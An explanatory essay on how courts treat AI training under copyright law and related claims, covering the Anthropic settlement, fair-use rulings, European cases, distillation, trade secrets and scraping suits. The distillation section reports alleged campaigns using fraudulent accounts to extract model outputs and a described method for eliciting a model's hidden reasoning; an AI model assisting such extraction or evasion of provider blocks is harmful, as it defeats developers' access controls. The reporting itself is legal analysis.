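Unlike the families suing over chatbot deaths, a copyright owner in the United States does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. A company that copies a protected work without permission is liable however careful it was, unless it has a defence. An owner who registered the work early enough can also collect a sum set by statute without proving a loss. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. Lawyers on both sides call this the largest copyright recovery in American history, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*.

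That money was for pirated books. American judges have not agreed on how to decide whether a developer owes anything for training a model on books it acquired legally.

### Where the copying happens

Copyright protects expression, the particular words, notes or lines used to convey an idea. Anyone may use the ideas, facts, methods and general style in a work, so a historian owns her sentences about a battle but not its date. To qualify for protection, the author must have created the work independently and with some minimal degree of creativity, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware put it in 2025. The owner has the exclusive right to copy the work, distribute copies and adapt it.

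A developer can copy a book at several points. It first gets the text by scanning a paper copy, saving a web page or downloading a pirated file, and stores it in a collection. During training, its computers load the text in pieces and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts the next word better. The weights mostly capture patterns across many texts, but a model can also memorise a passage that appears often in its training data and later reproduce it almost word for word in an answer to a user. Anderson points out in a law-journal note on AI and copyright that removing duplicates from the data reduces this risk.

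A judge can find one of these copies lawful and another unlawful, as happened in Anthropic's case.

### The four factors

A developer that has copied a protected work can still escape liability by showing fair use, an American defence that allows some copying without permission. A federal statute tells judges to weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
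2. The nature of the work. Novels and songs get more protection than factual writing.
3. How much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

The first and fourth factors usually decide the case. Under the first, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", which roughly means it serves a different purpose from the original. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court let Google scan millions of library books for a search index that showed users only snippets. The index helped people find books and was no substitute for reading them. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph, and both pictures served to illustrate stories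 about Prince. Warhol's new style did not outweigh that shared purpose.

AI developers compare training to Google's book scanning, since both extract information from books without republishing them. Authors reply that Google's index, unlike an AI model, can't write a novel.

### Bought books and pirated books

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in 2024. To build its library, the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated files, many of them duplicates, from collections such as Library Genesis (LibGen). It had later spent millions of dollars on printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. It trained models on selections from both sources.

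In June 2025, before any trial in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on whether each kind of copying was fair use. He held that training was fair use and highly transformative, because the model learned from the books in order to produce different text. The authors who sued had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work. Scanning purchased books was also fair use, since Anthropic had only replaced paper copies it owned with digital ones. But he refused to excuse the pirated library. Anthropic had kept those files for general use, including some it had decided not to train on, and each took the place of a copy it could have bought.

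The authors also complained that Claude would enable a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to competing books.

### Market dilution

Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, rejected that comparison two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative, but he gave more weight to the fourth factor and thought that developers who train on protected works without permission would often break the law.

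Chhabria considered three ways the training might have hurt the market for the authors' books. One was that Llama might reproduce them, but the evidence showed it could not produce more than about 50 words from any of them. Another was that the authors had lost the fees Meta would have paid for a licence. He called this circular, because Meta owed a fee only if the law required a licence, which was the question before him.

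Chhabria took the remaining theory, market dilution, much more seriously. A model can generate vast numbers of romances or spy stories at almost no cost, and these can take buyers from an existing book without copying a sentence of it. He thought that little-known writers of popular fiction were more likely to lose sales this way than famous ones. But the thirteen authors had barely raised the theory and had offered no real evidence for it, so Meta won. The ruling binds only those authors, and it shows future plaintiffs what to argue and prove.

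Those plaintiffs do not have to show that copying their own books made the dilution worse, because the fourth fair-use factor concerns what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. This answers an objection they will face, that a model trained on every romance except one would dilute the market for that one just as much, so copying it did not hurt its author.

Economists may still have doubts, because income lost to new competitors is normally a pecuniary externality, in which readers gain what the author loses. But copyright restricts some competition on purpose, because too few people would write if anyone could sell copies of their work. By this reasoning, dilution harms society only to the extent that it leaves readers with fewer books they value, which falling sales alone would not show.

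### A competitor built from summaries

On 29 September 2026, an American appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). Westlaw, a service owned by Thomson Reuters, publishes court opinions with headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from opinions. According to the ruling, a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages as answers, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters based many of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" answers were most often the passages Westlaw had linked to those headnotes.

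The Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld a ruling that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 Westlaw headnotes and that this was not fair use. ROSS argued that it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court still called the use "minimally transformative at best". Westlaw and ROSS both used the headnotes to help lawyers find law.

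*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the court weighed the remaining fair use factors. The second slightly favoured ROSS because headnotes are largely factual. On the third, ROSS pointed out that it had taken less than 0.1% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but this did not help because it could have written its questions from some ten million court opinions that nobody owns. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. The fourth favoured Thomson Reuters because ROSS had set out to replace Westlaw and some law firms had switched.

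Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling on both fair use and merger, the doctrine that denies copyright protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The worry about merger is reasonable, because a writer has little freedom when summarising a legal rule accurately in one sentence. The court answered that editors still had to choose which point to summarise, which facts to include and how to phrase them.

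The case's relevance to chatbots is less clear. Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, meaning it created no new expression. The trial judge had made the same point in 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's fair use analysis should concern those defendants.

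Only some of the differences favour the chatbot companies. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact*, notes that ROSS competed more directly with its source than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do, but that headnotes are less creative than most of the works in those suits. So a novelist would do better than Thomson Reuters on the second factor and probably worse on the first and fourth. On the third, a chatbot developer can say that it had no free substitute for modern prose, whereas ROSS had ten million. Authors would answer that the developer could have bought licences.

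Thomson Reuters may collect very little from its win against ROSS, which matters mainly as a warning to companies that can still pay. ROSS closed its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) notes that ROSS was bankrupt by the time the trial court ruled in 2025.

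### The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

Novelists and the Authors Guild sued OpenAI in 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. Judge Sidney Stein in New York is handling these and similar suits together. They were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The California and Third Circuit rulings do not bind him.

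Unlike the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the *Times* has evidence from the chatbot's output. Its complaint includes long passages from its articles that ChatGPT allegedly reproduced almost word for word. OpenAI answers that the newspaper obtained them by manipulating the chatbot with unusual prompts. The *Times* can also argue that its position is more like Thomson Reuters's than a novelist's is, because a reader who gets the substance of an article from a chatbot may not visit the newspaper's site. In October 2025, Judge Stein let authors proceed with a claim that ChatGPT's detailed summaries of their novels also infringe copyright.

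The *Times* also claims that OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to infringement by people who used ChatGPT to obtain its articles, and in April 2025 Judge Stein allowed that claim to proceed. According to Anderson, the judge found it plausible that the companies knew or should have known about this copying, and stressed their continuing relationship with users. The claim looks weaker since *Cox v. Sony* (March 2026), in which the Supreme Court held that an internet provider is not liable for its customers' piracy merely because it knew of it and kept serving them. The provider must have intended its service to be used for infringement. The main claims, that the companies themselves copied the articles and books, do not depend on that rule.

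### What the $1.5 billion paid for

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated files, set for December 2025. In July he let the three writers represent other copyright owners in a class action. According to AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*, the class covered only piracy claims over books registered with the US Copyright Office in time. The seven million files yielded a list of 482,460 works.

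A court can award statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The total can be very large when one defendant has copied a whole library.

| Payment per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million |
| About $3,100 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion |
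| $150,000 (maximum for wilful infringement) | $72.4 billion |

In March 2025, investors had valued the whole of Anthropic at $61.5 billion. Settlement could be attractive to the company even if it ignored the worst possible outcome. Suppose its lawyers saw a 90 per cent chance of the minimum award and a 10 per cent chance of $30,000 per work. The expected cost of losing would have been about $1.8 billion, more than the settlement, before counting legal fees or the risk of a wilfulness finding. Those odds are invented, but they show how a small chance of a high award can make settling cheaper than the expected cost of losing.

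Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak, 2026, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*). Owners of 1,802 works, about 0.4 per cent of the list, opted out and can still sue on their own. The other owners will receive roughly $3,000 per work before fees and costs, and the author and publisher of a trade book often split that payment. The news site Silicon Canals reports that Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027.

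Owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works by April. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites estimates that participation in class actions averages below 10 per cent. It also explains that the whole fund, less fees and expenses, goes to those who claim. The victims were easier to find than those of most other kinds of harm, because the pirate libraries' catalogues identified the books and the copyright register identified many of the owners.

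The settlement did not put a price on training, because the class had no training claim to settle. Lieff Cabraser's *Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic*, a page by the authors' lawyers, describes the core issue as the downloading and use of books from pirated libraries. The agreement sets no precedent and releases Anthropic only from claims over past conduct. It gives the company no licence for future training and leaves copyright owners free to sue over Claude's output.

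Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could lawfully have bought one copy of each listed book and trained on it without owing the author anything more. At $20 a copy, the books would have cost about $9.6 million, and the settlement is about 155 times that. Polinsky and Shavell defend a rule that multiplies damages to make up for the times wrongdoers escape liability. If the harm was one lost sale per book, the settlement would fit that rule only if developers got away with this kind of piracy about 154 times in 155.

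Anthropic therefore paid far more than the books cost, and other developers have a strong reason to buy their copies. But an author earns a royalty of perhaps a dollar or two when a developer buys her book new, and nothing when it buys a second-hand copy.

### Germany and England

European law handles training differently. A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has reserved that right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. An owner who has reserved it can ask developers for a fee.

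In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled on how far this permission goes. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs largely intact in response to simple prompts. The court found that the model's weights contained the lyrics, and that this was legally a copy even though the weights are only numbers. The exception for analysis did not apply, because memorising a song goes beyond extracting information from it. The court held OpenAI responsible for the output and liable for damages, rejecting its argument that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. OpenAI could still appeal to Munich's higher regional court.

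A week earlier, the High Court in London had taken nearly the opposite view of what a model is, in a case the photo agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. It still argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by offering the model there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this because she found that the model's weights had never stored any of Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over images in which early versions of the generator had reproduced its watermark. In December 2025, she gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

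The two rulings differ partly because GEMA could extract its lyrics on demand, whereas the English judge found no stored pictures. The German ruling gives developers a reason to prevent memorisation, which they can do fairly cheaply by removing duplicates from the training data and filtering answers. They would then owe GEMA nothing on this ground. The English ruling lets a company train a model abroad and sell it in Britain, as long as the weights contain no copies.

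### Should developers have to pay for learning?

Law professors filed briefs on both sides of the ROSS appeal. *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025) supported Thomson Reuters. In *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs*, Tushnet (2025) says that she and four colleagues argued that training is fair use.

The best argument for licensing is that text is an input like any other. A developer pays for its chips, electricity and engineers, but if it gets writing free, it has no reason to consider what the writing cost to produce. The writing clearly has value as training data. Thomson Reuters used the same headnotes to train its own search function, and in 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a title for a three-year AI licence. The cost of bargaining, which was Coase's obstacle, is often low here. And if chatbots take the readers who used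 to pay for reporting, there will be less of it, which will hurt both readers and the developers of later models. In the ROSS appeal, the news publishers' group N/MA (2025) made a related argument, that the copying had usurped both the direct market for the headnotes and the markets derived from it.

The opposing argument is that people have never owed copyright fees for what they learn from a book. A novelist who has read a thousand thrillers owes their authors nothing for her sense of pace. Sag has long defended "non-expressive use", the idea that copying should be free when it does not communicate the author's expression to anyone. A machine that counts words or learns grammar from a novel does not compete with the novel for readers. A fee would also be inefficient, on this view, because it would discourage copying that uses nothing up. The only economic case for a fee is that it leads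 people to write more, and for most authors it might not. If developers set aside $1 billion a year for ten million books, each book would earn $100 a year. The cost of tracing and paying millions of owners would fall hardest on small developers and universities.

The case for letting developers learn from work for free is weakened by Chhabria's reply to Alsup that a pupil who learns to write well cannot then produce books at the rate a model can. Collecting societies such as GEMA also already license huge catalogues for one fee, so the cost of finding owners is not a decisive objection to making developers pay. But the licensing market is weaker support for payment than it looks, because developers may be buying licences mainly to avoid lawsuits. The fees would then reflect uncertainty about the law as well as the value of the text.

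What a developer owes depends largely on whether its product replaces the work it copied. A search engine trained on Westlaw's summaries to replace Westlaw threatens the income that funds those summaries, and a licence would cost little compared with that harm. One novel among millions contributes almost nothing to a general-purpose model, and its author loses few readers who wanted that particular book. On this approach, the Third Circuit was right about ROSS, and Judge Alsup may have been right about training, at least on the evidence before him. News is the hard case because a chatbot can convey what a reporter discovered without using any of her sentences.

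### Who gets nothing

Suppose the illustrator lost her clients to an image generator whose developer had copied her drawings. If she registered the copyright in time, she can sue for statutory damages, and a developer that took the drawings from a pirate site has good reason to settle. But most working illustrators do not register every drawing. An American has to register before she can sue at all, and if she registers only after the copying began, she generally cannot claim statutory damages or legal fees, only her actual loss and whatever profit the developer made from her drawings. Because she is one artist among the makers of billions of images, that might amount to a small licence fee, while the lawsuit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

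The same rule shaped the Anthropic settlement. An author whose book was in the pirated library but not properly registered received nothing from the fund, although Anthropic had treated her book the same way as the registered ones.

Copyright doesn't protect an artist's style, even if she has registered her work. If a client uses an image generator to get a picture in her style, and the picture doesn't copy any particular drawing, she can't recover the lost commission under copyright law. A newspaper that spends a year on an investigation owns its article but not the facts in it, so a chatbot can report those facts the next morning. Under the market dilution theory, a court might count some lost sales when deciding whether training was fair use, but only if the developer copied a protected work, so a translator who loses her livelihood to a model trained entirely on licensed text has no copyright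 claim.

Owners who have no remedy under copyright law have begun to try other claims, including conversion (the civil counterpart of theft) and suits over scraping or bypassing technical barriers. These claims depend on how the developer obtained the data, regardless of how it later used the data.

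## Does taking data without permission count as theft or illegal access?

Authors and artists often call unlicensed AI training theft. In law, theft normally means depriving an owner of something. When a developer copies a web page, the owner may lose a fee or control over who uses the text, but still has the text. Plaintiffs who accused AI developers of stealing data have so far failed on that claim. They have done better when they could challenge how the company got the data, for example by breaking a contract or getting past a technical barrier.

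### Copying and stealing

The leading American case is *Dowling v. United States* (1985). Paul Dowling sold bootleg Elvis Presley recordings without paying the owners of the songs, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against moving stolen goods between states. The Supreme Court reversed his convictions on those charges. It reasoned that an infringer uses a work without permission but does not take control of the copyright or wholly deprive the owner of it, and that Congress had set separate penalties for infringement.

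*Dowling* interpreted one criminal statute and did not decide what state courts could do in civil cases. The usual civil claim is conversion, which means treating another person's property as one's own. Courts first applied it to physical goods but have extended it to some intangible property. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a federal appeals court let the original owner of the domain name sex.com sue the registrar that had transferred it to a fraudster on the basis of a forged letter. The court asked whether the owner's interest was precisely defined, whether one person could control it exclusively, and whether the owner had a legitimate claim to that control. Exclusive control is easy to show for a domain name, which only one person can hold at a time, but hard to show for a public forum post.

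Taking data can also count as conversion if the owner loses access to it. New York's highest court allowed a conversion claim in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), where an insurer had taken back a computer system and cut an agent off from his own records. In *FMC v. Capital Cities* (1990), a television network had copies of a defence contractor's documents. A federal appeals court said that keeping copies is not ordinarily conversion, but the contractor won because its originals had disappeared and the network would not share its copies. Scraping, the automated copying of web pages, almost never deprives the owner of the data.

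Plaintiffs can recover more under Section 496 of California's Penal Code, which makes it a crime to receive property that one knows was obtained by theft. The victim can sue for three times the actual damages, plus legal fees, without waiting for a prosecution. In *Siry Investment v. Farkhondehpour* (2022), California's Supreme Court applied the law to people who had diverted money from a partnership, so it isn't limited to dealers in stolen goods. The plaintiff still has to prove criminal intent.

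Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, tripling damages gives the right deterrent if about one taker in three has to pay. Deciding what amount to triple is harder. One person's posts might be worth a few cents to a developer, so nobody would sue over them alone. If each person's posts were worth a dollar and 100 million people sued together, the tripled award would be $300 million.

In June 2023, plaintiffs sued OpenAI and Microsoft in *P.M. v. OpenAI*. Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) accused the companies of stealing "the contents of the internet" and included claims for receiving stolen property, conversion and unjust enrichment. The plaintiffs relied on *Calhoun v. Google* (2021), in which a federal judge had treated personal information as property, and sought a share of the companies' revenue as "data dividends". They also alleged that the companies had not returned the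 information, even though the plaintiffs still had it.

No judge ruled on those claims, because the plaintiffs dropped the suit that September, according to Law360's *P.M. et al v. OpenAI LP et al* (2023). A second *Class Action Complaint*, in the case now called *Cousart v. OpenAI*, again included claims for receipt of stolen property and conversion. Judge Chhabria, who later decided *Kadrey*, dismissed it in May 2024 but allowed the plaintiffs to try again. He complained that its 204 pages made the legal claims nearly impossible to assess, and wrote that the plaintiffs were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting", according to Brittain's *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now* (2024). Two weeks later, another judge cited that ruling in provisionally dismissing a similar suit against Google, according to Law360 (2024).

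These dismissals leave largely open whether data can be stolen, since Chhabria objected to how the lawyers had written the complaint. But the plaintiffs in *Millette v. OpenAI* also gave up on state law. They did not oppose the dismissal of their state claims and went ahead with copyright alone (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

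### How copyright law displaces state claims

One reason for giving up is pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Under section 301 of the Copyright Act, a state claim fails if it concerns the kind of work that copyright covers, such as text or pictures, and the right it enforces is equivalent to one of copyright's own, such as the right to make copies. To survive, the claim needs an extra element that makes the wrong different in kind from copyright infringement. Breaking a promise of secrecy counts as an extra element, but copying on purpose doesn't, because it is still only copying.

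Pre-emption has been a particular obstacle to claims of unjust enrichment, which argue that the defendant should hand over a benefit it unfairly gained at the plaintiff's expense. Such a claim would suit people whose data is worth far more to a developer than to them, because a court would look at the developer's gain. In December 2025, Judge Stein held that copyright law pre-empted an unjust enrichment claim by Ziff Davis, the publisher of Mashable and CNET, over OpenAI's use of its articles for training. Barry Sookman (2025) notes that the judge followed earlier rulings in suits against GitHub and Stability AI.

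Novelists suing OpenAI in *Tremblay v. OpenAI, Inc* lost the same claim in February 2024 for another reason. The judge found they had not alleged that OpenAI obtained the benefit "through fraud, mistake, coercion, or request" (Howard and Russell, 2024). That July, she dismissed their unfair competition claim because of pre-emption (Akin's *Unfair Competition Claims Dismissed from OpenAI Copyright Case*, 2024).

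Section 301 of the Copyright Act can leave people with no claim at all, because courts generally read it to block state claims over more material than copyright protects. For example, if someone copies the facts in a newspaper article, the publisher has no copyright claim because nobody owns facts, and section 301 blocks a state claim for the copying because the article is the kind of work that copyright law governs.

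Newspapers have one narrow way around this. During the First World War, the International News Service took the Associated Press's reports from bulletin boards and early editions and sold them to rival papers. The Supreme Court stopped it in *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), on the ground that a competitor should not profit from another's work in gathering news. In *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this claim, known as "hot news" misappropriation, survives pre-emption only for time-sensitive information that was costly to gather, and only against a direct competitor whose free-riding threatens to make gathering it not worthwhile. A newspaper might use the claim against a company whose chatbot repeats an investigation published that morning, but it would not help against a company that trained a model on last year's papers.

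### Distillation and trade secrets

AI developers also accuse other companies of taking their work through distillation. A company distills a better model by sending it a large number of prompts, recording the answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. It can do this without seeing the better model's weights or code.

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting data from American AI models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies alleged that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of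 text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The companies allegedly hid behind fraudulent accounts and resellers that disguised where the requests came from. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development. No court has tested them.

Distillation is also common among American companies. Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to each other (Sokhansanj 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). The American companies say the Chinese companies differed in the scale of their distillation and their use of deception. Anthropic said in February that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of those exchanges.

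Sokhansanj concludes that distillation is not theft of a model under current law. An AI system cannot be an author under copyright law, so nobody owns its raw output. Distillation also does not infringe a patent, because copying a model's answers does not copy a patented method.

Trade secret law is a more serious possibility. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner can sue someone who acquires the secret by improper means, such as bribery or misrepresentation, or who uses it knowing that someone else acquired it that way. The owner can recover its own loss and the defendant's gain, and a court can add up to twice that amount if the conduct was wilful and malicious. But the statute expressly allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made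 by studying it.

The weights of a closed model are a good example of a trade secret, but its answers are not, because the company sells them to anyone with an account. The distiller's defence is that it studied a product it had paid to use. The company would reply that an ordinary customer doesn't need thousands of false identities. According to Rutgers, judges have to decide whether distillation is more like buying a product to take it apart or flying over an unfinished plant to see inside. The second comparison comes from *duPont v. Christopher* (1970), in which a federal appeals court treated aerial photography of a half-built chemical plant as improper, even though the photographers had broken no other law. Sarah Tishler, a trade secrets lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, says courts have not explicitly decided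 whether distillation breaks the 2016 Act.

The agencies' September advisory may help the American companies because it alleges that MiniMax extracted reasoning data. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the companies' case would be stronger if distillers had obtained a model's full private reasoning, which developers usually hide from users, but that there was no evidence of this. According to The Next Web, the agencies also described a way to get at hidden reasoning, in which the distiller waits for the model to answer, then tells it to imagine how it got there and write out the steps. A court would have to determine how closely that account matches the hidden text. If the model makes up a plausible explanation afterwards, the distiller has obtained something useful but not the hidden reasoning itself.

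Even when the secrets are real, their owner must show that the defendant itself did something wrong. In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of acquiring its secrets by hiring its staff. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she found xAI had pointed only to eight employees who left at around the same time, and that she let xAI amend its complaint. European law seems to protect developers from distillation no better. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* argues that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive permits some reverse engineering unless a contract forbids it, and that answers available to thousands of users can hardly be confidential.

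The remaining claim is breach of contract. AI companies' terms of service typically forbid customers to use outputs to build a competing model, and a distiller with an account has agreed to those terms. But the company still has to prove what it lost and collect the money, and an American judgment is hard to enforce in China.

AI companies' complaints about distillers resemble publishers' complaints about AI companies. Both accuse a company of making automated requests on a vast scale, ignoring the terms on offer, and training a product that may compete with its source. Publishers have the stronger claim to own what was taken, because a novel or an article has an author and a chatbot's answer does not. AI companies have the stronger complaint about access, if the allegations about false accounts are true. A distiller with a paid account has paid something, whereas AI companies pay nothing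 for the web pages they copy with automated programs called crawlers.

A developer can consistently defend learning from public text while objecting to fraud. It will have a harder time defending training on other people's work without permission if it also says that nobody may learn from its model's answers. Sokhansanj adds that giving the leading companies broad rights over their models' outputs would concentrate the industry further, because they would keep learning from everyone else.

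### What counts as access without authorization?

The main US law on computer access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It covers anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding their authorized access. It is a criminal statute, but victims can also sue. They must usually show at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

The Supreme Court narrowed the phrase "exceeds authorized access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose, and the Court held that he had not broken the statute. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, so someone allowed into part of a computer does not break the statute by using that access for a bad reason. The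 Court left open whether only technical barriers limit access or whether written rules can too.

hiQ Labs copied LinkedIn members' public profiles and sold employers predictions about which staff might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop and tried to block it. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California and other western states, found that copying pages open to everyone probably isn't access "without authorization" under the federal hacking statute. The court was deciding only whether hiQ could keep its access while the case continued. Later that year, LinkedIn won under contract law when the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ, by then out of business, accepted a $500,000 judgment.

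Courts have treated data behind a login differently. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Raising New Questions of Fraud and Privacy Liability* (2026) recounts *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same appeals court held a company liable for continuing to collect data from users' accounts after Facebook had sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet addresses. Amazon's suit over Perplexity's shopping agent tests whether a customer's own password gives the agent enough permission.

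By this standard, distillers are more likely to be liable under the CFAA than most web crawlers are. Ordinary breaches of a chatbot's terms are probably not enough after *Van Buren*, but Sokhansanj thinks a company that opens false accounts after the provider has cut it off could be liable. The provider might still recover less than it wants, because *Van Buren* describes loss under the statute as focused on technological harm, such as the cost of investigating an intrusion and repairing systems. That does not obviously include profits lost to a cheaper rival.

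### Reddit against Anthropic

Reddit, a discussion site whose posts are valuable for training chatbots, has sued several AI companies without claiming copyright infringement. One reason is that users generally own their posts, and Reddit only has permission to use them. An intellectual property lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* also says that copyright claims are harder to prove and that state law gives Reddit "more levers".

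Reddit sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court in June 2025, alleging that the company had used bots to scrape posts for training Claude. Its five claims were breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with Reddit's contracts with its users, and unfair competition. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really a copyright dispute. If so, Anthropic could argue fair use, which is not a defense to breach of contract.

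In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to state court. She found an extra element in every claim, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026). The contract restricted access for commercial scraping, the unjust enrichment claim rested partly on bypassed safeguards and false statements, and the interference claim concerned Reddit's privacy promises to its users. She also wrote that the court "finds" Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, explains that she was relying on Reddit's allegations and deciding only which court should hear the case.

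Anthropic then repeated the pre-emption argument in state court. Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August. Miller's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (2026) reports that the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's point about privacy but gave no sign of how he would rule.

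The first of the contract claim's two difficulties is showing that Anthropic agreed to Reddit's terms. *Unsettled Law* (Atkinson and Morrison, 2024) distinguishes "clickwrap" terms, which a visitor accepts by clicking, from "browsewrap" terms, which supposedly bind anyone who uses the site. A crawler doesn't click to accept terms, so Reddit must persuade a court that Anthropic knew the terms and accepted them by continuing to use the site.

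The second is pre-emption, on which Judge Alsup took nearly the opposite view in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X, formerly Twitter, had sued a company that scraped and sold public posts. Alsup held that X could not use its terms to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users, because that would in effect create a private copyright system. Reddit has an answer that X lacked, because of its promises to its users. If people can delete a post about their addiction or divorce, and Reddit requires its licensees to respect the deletion, a company that keeps the post has done more than copy it. The argument is much weaker for a post that its author is happy to leave up. Any damages would go to Reddit, not to the people who wrote the posts.

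Trespass to chattels means interfering with someone's movable property, which includes their servers. The leading case is *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel engineer had sent six rounds of emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 employees. California's Supreme Court ruled for him because the emails had not damaged or slowed Intel's computers. The court did not count the time staff spent reading the emails as harm to the computers.

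Reddit may struggle to meet this test on the figures so far. Rijo reports that Reddit alleges about 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots. Reddit has more than 100 million users a day, so even if all those visits had come on one day, there would have been about one for every thousand users.

### Getting past a technical lock

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted works. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proof of loss. A million automated requests could in theory cost at least $200 million, if the court counted each one as a separate act.

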